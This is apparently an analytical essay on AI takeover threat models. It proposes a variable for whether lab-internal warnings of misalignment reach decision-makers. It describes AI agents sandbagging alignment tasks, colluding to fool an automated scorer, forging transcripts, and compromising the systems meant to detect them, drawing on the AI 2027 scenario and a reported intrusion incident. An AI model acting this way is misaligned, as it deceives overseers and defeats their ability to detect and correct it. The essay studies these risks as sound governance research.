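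More recent work concentrates on the AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about the risk of losing control because they disagree about future capabilities, behavioural tendencies and deployment. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the risk into three factors and 13 aspects, which evaluators assess from a system's behaviour. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that there is some evidence for it, much of it from artificial settings. The term does not mean that loss of control is unlikely. None of the eight properties describes the developer's organisation, which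 is reasonable in a review of AI behaviour, but it means that a regulator could not use the review to predict whether a lab would act on a bad test result.

The closest existing approach comes from safety engineering. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) treats an accident as a failure to keep a process within safe limits. A controller acts on a "process model", its picture of what the process is doing, and sensors keep that picture up to date. Control can fail because the picture is wrong or information arrives late. In an AI lab, the decision-maker would be the controller and the reporting chain would be part of the sensors. But the paper analyses only a simple system with one controller, already in operation. It leaves systems with no single controller, or where people and AI share control, for later work,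 and these would include most large AI labs.

### A committee that hears both sides

*AI 2027* (2025), a forecast by former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is written as a story about OpenBrain, an invented American company. In September 2027, OpenBrain has a model, Agent-4, that does AI research better than any human, and an older model, Agent-3, helps monitor it.

Agent-3 finds that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when random noise is added to its workings, which would make sense if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage those tasks. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover surprisingly often, though such probes give false alarms. Each anomaly could have an innocent explanation. OpenBrain's alignment researchers compile them in a memo, and the safety team asks the company's leaders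 to stop using Agent-4. The leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

A whistleblower then leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. In the uproar that follows, the US government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. Worried researchers tell the committee that Agent-4 may be misaligned, and others reply that the evidence is inconclusive. The chief executive proposes more safety training and better monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

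From this point the story has two endings, one in which OpenBrain races ahead and one in which it slows down. The committee has heard the same evidence in both, so Kokotajlo and his colleagues vary what decision-makers do with a finding but not whether it reaches them. They could have written a third ending in which a team lead rewrote the memo as a note about noisy probes and the leaders never met to discuss it, and a fourth in which nobody leaked the memo and the government never joined the decision. The plot already depends on information getting through twice, first when researchers combine several weak signs and again when the whistleblower goes to the press.

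The sequels change other assumptions. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind. The scenario also departs from the original's slowdown ending, in which OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes what Kokotajlo's team thinks should happen instead. In Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox's summary, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway AI self-improvement, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. Under such a ban, safety would depend less on how one company interprets its own evidence, but inspectors would still have to report their findings to someone who could enforce the agreement.

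### Defining the variable

The proposed variable, which could be called transmission, is whether evidence inside the lab reaches those who can act on it, in time and without being weakened. Evidence counts once a person or a monitoring program has identified it as a cause for concern, so an unread transcript does not count. It arrives in time if the decision-maker can still change the relevant decision. It has not been weakened if the decision-maker learns the main observations, how seriously the observer took them and what the observer recommended.

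| Value | What the records would show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | The decision-maker received a fair account before deciding | NASA's chief engineer and head of safety objected to a 2006 shuttle launch, and the head of NASA heard them out |
| Late | The account was fair but came after it could have changed the decision | OpenAI held its finding about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before telling the agency |
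| Weakened | The account came in time but made the problem seem milder, less certain or of another kind | An 18-page analysis of O-ring damage became one chart that did not mention temperature |
| Missing | The decision-maker received no account | The officials who approved Challenger's launch did not hear of the engineers' objections |

NASA launched anyway in the 2006 case. The value for transmission is still "intact", because transmission covers only what reached the decision-maker, not what he then believed or did.

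An analyst has to say which decision-maker the value refers to, because a finding can reach a chief executive intact but never reach the board or the government. If a finding arrives both late and weakened, the analyst should record both.

"Weakened" is the hardest value to assign, because reviewers sometimes make a report milder by correcting a mistake. One way to tell the difference is to show the first observer the final version and the evidence for each change. If the observer agrees with the changes, the milder report is a correction. This would not work if the observer felt pressured to agree, so someone outside the team should ask them.

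### The case for including it

The argument for the variable has five premises.

1. Some dangerously misaligned models give themselves away before a takeover becomes irreversible, and someone notices. The agents in the Hugging Face case did so weeks before the intrusion, but they were not trying hard to hide from people.
2. Evidence that someone has noticed does not always reach the people who could act on it. This has the strongest support, from NASA as well as from AI labs.
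3. The AI's speed, number and goals do not determine whether the evidence arrives. Engineers' warnings got lost at NASA without any AI being involved, so some of the causes must lie in the organisation.
4. Decision-makers would sometimes act differently if the evidence arrived. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after bad test results, although it was under heavy outside pressure at the time.
5. Acting would sometimes prevent the takeover. This is the least certain premise, because nobody has ever had to stop one, and a pause at one lab might achieve little if its rivals continued.

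If all five are true, two scenarios with the same speed, number and alignment can still end differently because a warning reached decision-makers in only one of them. A forecaster without a variable for this would have to attribute the difference to something else, probably more reckless leaders.

How much transmission matters depends on the other quantities. Suppose that a lab has trained a dangerously misaligned model. Let *e* be the chance that someone inside the lab has noticed evidence of this, and *r* the chance that the evidence then arrives intact and in time. Decision-makers act with probability *a*₁ if it arrives. If it does not, they may still act out of general caution, with probability *a*₀. The evidence arrives with probability *e* × *r*, so the overall chance of action is *er* × *a*₁ + (1 − *er*) × *a*₀, which simplifies to

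*a*₀ + *e* × *r* × (*a*₁ − *a*₀).

Take *e* = 0.6 and *a*₀ = 0.1. These figures, like all the others in this example, are invented.

| Chance that leaders act on a warning (*a*₁) | Chance of action if *r* = 0.4 | Chance of action if *r* = 0.9 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 24.4% | 42.4% | 18 points |
| 0.2 | 12.4% | 15.4% | 3 points |

The same improvement in reporting is worth six times as much when leaders are responsive. Better reporting also makes better detection more valuable, because the model multiplies detection (*e*) by reporting (*r*). With responsive leaders, raising *e* from 0.6 to 0.9 adds about 7 points if *r* is 0.4 and about 16 points if *r* is 0.9. A lab that buys more monitors without fixing its reporting chain would miss more than half the possible benefit.

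The formula leaves out two complications. First, action may come too late or fail. If it works only half the time, the 18-point gain prevents a takeover in at most 9 cases out of 100. Second, better reporting could make leaders complacent, because they would reasonably find silence more reassuring than before. If this halves *a*₀, from 0.1 to 0.05, when *r* rises to 0.9, the gain falls from 18 points to about 16 with responsive leaders, and from 3 points to less than 1 with unresponsive leaders.

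### When responsive leaders hear more, or less

So far, the chance that a warning arrives has not depended on who would receive it, but in practice it probably does. Suppose that half of all labs have responsive leaders, who act on 70% of the warnings they receive, and half have unresponsive leaders, who act on 20%. Across all the labs, 40% of warnings reach leaders. A reform raises this to 90% at every lab.

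| Who hears more before the reform | *r* for responsive leaders | *r* for unresponsive leaders | Chance of action before | Chance of action after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hear the same | 0.4 | 0.4 | 18.4% | 28.9% | 10.5 points |
| Responsive leaders | 0.7 | 0.1 | 22.9% | 28.9% | 6 points |
| Unresponsive leaders | 0.1 | 0.7 | 13.9% | 28.9% | 15 points |

Staff may tell responsive leaders more because they have seen earlier reports lead to action. In that case, the reform adds only 6 points, since most of the warnings it recovers go to leaders who would probably ignore them. But a manager with a launch date has more reason to hide a problem from an executive who would stop the launch than from one who would let it proceed. If that effect is stronger, responsive leaders hear less, and the reform adds 15 points.

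Nobody knows which pattern is more common in AI labs, so estimating a reform's benefit from cases in which a warning arrived would be risky. If responsive leaders hear more, as in the middle row, 64% of the warnings that arrive lead to action. An analyst who applied that rate to every lab would predict a gain of 16 points from the reform instead of 6.

The strength of a warning can create a similar correlation, because an alarming finding is more likely both to reach leaders and to persuade them. The findings that don't reach leaders are therefore probably weaker than those that do, which reduces the benefit of recovering any one of them. But several weak findings together can be as persuasive as one strong finding.

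### Objections

Transmission is connected to competence and political will, but it is distinct from both. Competent leaders tend to set up good reporting, and leaders who want to know tend to find out, yet leaders can have one of the three and lack another. Challenger's launch director said he would have waited for warmer weather had he known of the engineers' objections, so he may have had the will to delay, and better reporting would have helped. OpenAI's decision-makers already knew that testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update but misjudged those doubts, so better reporting would have done little.

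The objection would succeed if competence and will predicted transmission almost perfectly, because a framework could then leave transmission out. Researchers could test this by having a different group rate each of the three factors in the same set of past cases, then checking how well the ratings for competence and will predict the ratings for transmission.

Leaders might continue no matter what they heard. Carlsmith argues that competition can push developers to accept more risk than they otherwise would, and that some may knowingly accept a small chance of their own death for a large enough reward. Similarly, OpenBrain's leaders hesitate to pause because doing so could give China the lead. If most leaders think this way, the 3-point gain is the realistic one, and a framework loses little by ignoring how evidence reaches them.

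But leaders have less drastic options than giving up their lead. When responders at OpenAI found agents exchanging messages on 27 June, the immediate question was whether to stop one test. An executive who would never halt a training run might still pause a test, switch on monitors or take away a model's internet access. The value of *a*₁ therefore depends on the action. It might be 0.2 for a long pause and 0.7 for a day's investigation. Evidence can also reach a board or a government that is willing to act when the company's executives are not, as the leaked memo does in *AI 2027*.

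A third worry is that a takeover could happen too fast for any reporting chain to work, or leave no evidence to report. In the sudden scenarios, a single system gains so much ability after deployment that nobody has time to respond. Carlsmith expects that as misaligned systems get better at predicting the consequences of their actions, they will make fewer mistakes that expose them. Uuk and colleagues warn that in the most severe cases, incidents may be impossible to detect, trace or recover from.

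Transmission matters very little in such scenarios. If *e* is 0.05 instead of 0.6, raising *r* from 0.4 to 0.9 adds only 1.5 percentage points, even when leaders are responsive. A framework can mark the variable "not applicable" when no one has noticed any evidence. But it should not apply that label to every fast scenario. A model that takes over within days of release may have had predecessors that misbehaved for months, and the decision to build it will have depended on what leaders knew about them.

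Perhaps the most difficult objection is that leaders who would not act on warnings create organisations that do not pass them on. Executives who ignore warnings teach their staff to stop sending them, and those who prefer not to know can avoid asking. Few warnings then reach leaders because they are unwilling to act. Reforming the reporting chain might achieve little, because the same executives could undo the reform or ignore the warnings it delivered.

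In this situation, the reform above added only 6 points, and it would add fewer if the executive resisted. Even then, whether warnings reach leaders is useful evidence about the leaders themselves. Suppose an outsider thinks a lab's leaders are equally likely to be responsive or unresponsive, and that warnings reach responsive leaders 70% of the time and unresponsive ones 10% of the time. If the outsider learns that a warning did not reach the leaders, the chance that they are unresponsive rises from 50% to 75%. The objection also overlooks cases in which an executive wants to know but a manager two levels down does not want to tell.

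Finally, *r* can be estimated. For past cases with good records, an analyst can compare the first account of a finding with the version the decision-maker read. Uuk and colleagues had three people independently rate the validity of each study and settled disagreements by majority vote, and the same method would work for these comparisons. For a lab that is still running, planted test cases would give a rough value of *r*, but it would probably be too high because staff have less reason to soften a planted case than a real finding that threatens a launch.

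Outsiders have neither kind of data, so they can't give a realistic value of *r* for a particular lab, but scenario writers can still state what they are assuming. Similarly, the distinction between outer and inner misalignment helps to tell scenarios apart, even though nobody can measure today which of them a future system will have.

### A warning from the July intrusion

One of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion published a personal essay about it the week their report appeared. The investigator had started with a mistaken picture of the incident, based on OpenAI's first public account and press reports. The investigator thought that a few agents had escaped separately and attacked Hugging Face to steal answers, and that the notes the agents left might be routine summaries.

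The agents had in fact worked together on a large scale. They already had a general way to work out the answers and were mainly trying to learn more about the automated scorer so they could fool it. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others.

The investigator was a specialist, so an official who had read only the early accounts would probably have understood the incident no better. OpenAI's leaders could have had fuller reports, so this does not show that they were misinformed.

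The essay's forecast is more worrying. The investigator felt that the incident was more than halfway from the simple cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In the feared scenario, agents set up a hidden operation on the AI company's own computers and compromise the systems meant to detect it. The company keeps supplying computing power and training more capable models, which help hide and expand the operation. As staff hand over more of their work, the agents gradually gain control of the company and its future models, and later perhaps of governments and armies that depend on them.

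On this route, *e* and *r* both fall as the danger grows, because fewer people would notice anything and the agents might influence the software that carries those people's reports. The agents at Hugging Face developed their ways of forging transcripts to deceive a scorer, but a human reviewer would read the same transcripts. Better reporting would therefore help most in the early stages, while agents are still careless. The investigator expected agents to be able to set up such a hidden operation within about six months of August 2026, and doubted that people would get another warning as clear as this one.

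The forecast is one person's judgement. "More than halfway" is not a probability, and nobody has a way to measure the distance. The essay also shows how easily a warning can become exaggerated as it spreads. One reader asked how a takeover could happen within six months. Another, drawing on the investigator's later clarification, explained that the six months seemed to refer to the ability to set up a hidden operation, not to a takeover.

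### Separate variable, part of a broader one, or left out

| Treatment | Where it works best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate variable | Slow scenarios in which staff see warning signs and the company continues | Adds many combinations, with little data to fill them |
| Part of a broader variable for the human response | General frameworks that compare many kinds of scenario | Can hide whether leaders ignored a warning or never received it |
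| Left out | Sudden takeovers, and studies of what an AI system can do | Makes a failure of reporting look like recklessness |

Making transmission a separate variable complicates a framework more than one might expect. Speed, number and alignment, with two values each, give eight types of scenario. Adding transmission with four values gives 32, and nobody could support most of the distinctions between them with evidence. Many would also be pointless, because transmission makes no difference in a scenario where leaders would never act.

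Several frameworks already have a broader category that could include what decision-makers know. Barrett and colleagues describe a 2018 scheme for classifying global catastrophes that has "prevention and mitigation failures" as one of its three dimensions. Carlsmith could divide decision-makers' beliefs into what the lab's staff have found and what its leaders have heard. Scenarios that assume an inadequate response to warning signs could include the reason it was inadequate.

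A broader variable for the human response seems the best default, as long as it separates four questions: whether anyone noticed the evidence, whether it reached a decision-maker, whether the decision-maker chose to act, and whether the action worked. A scenario writer could answer all four in a few sentences without adding scenario types.

Takeover frameworks should treat whether warnings reach decision-makers intact as a separate variable when the rest of a scenario is fixed and the disagreement is about why a lab went ahead. For example, a government planning for a slow takeover might compare a lab whose executives overrule an accurate warning with one whose executives never receive it. Legal limits on what executives may approve would help in the first lab. In the second, the executives might stop the model themselves if an outside evaluator showed them the transcripts.
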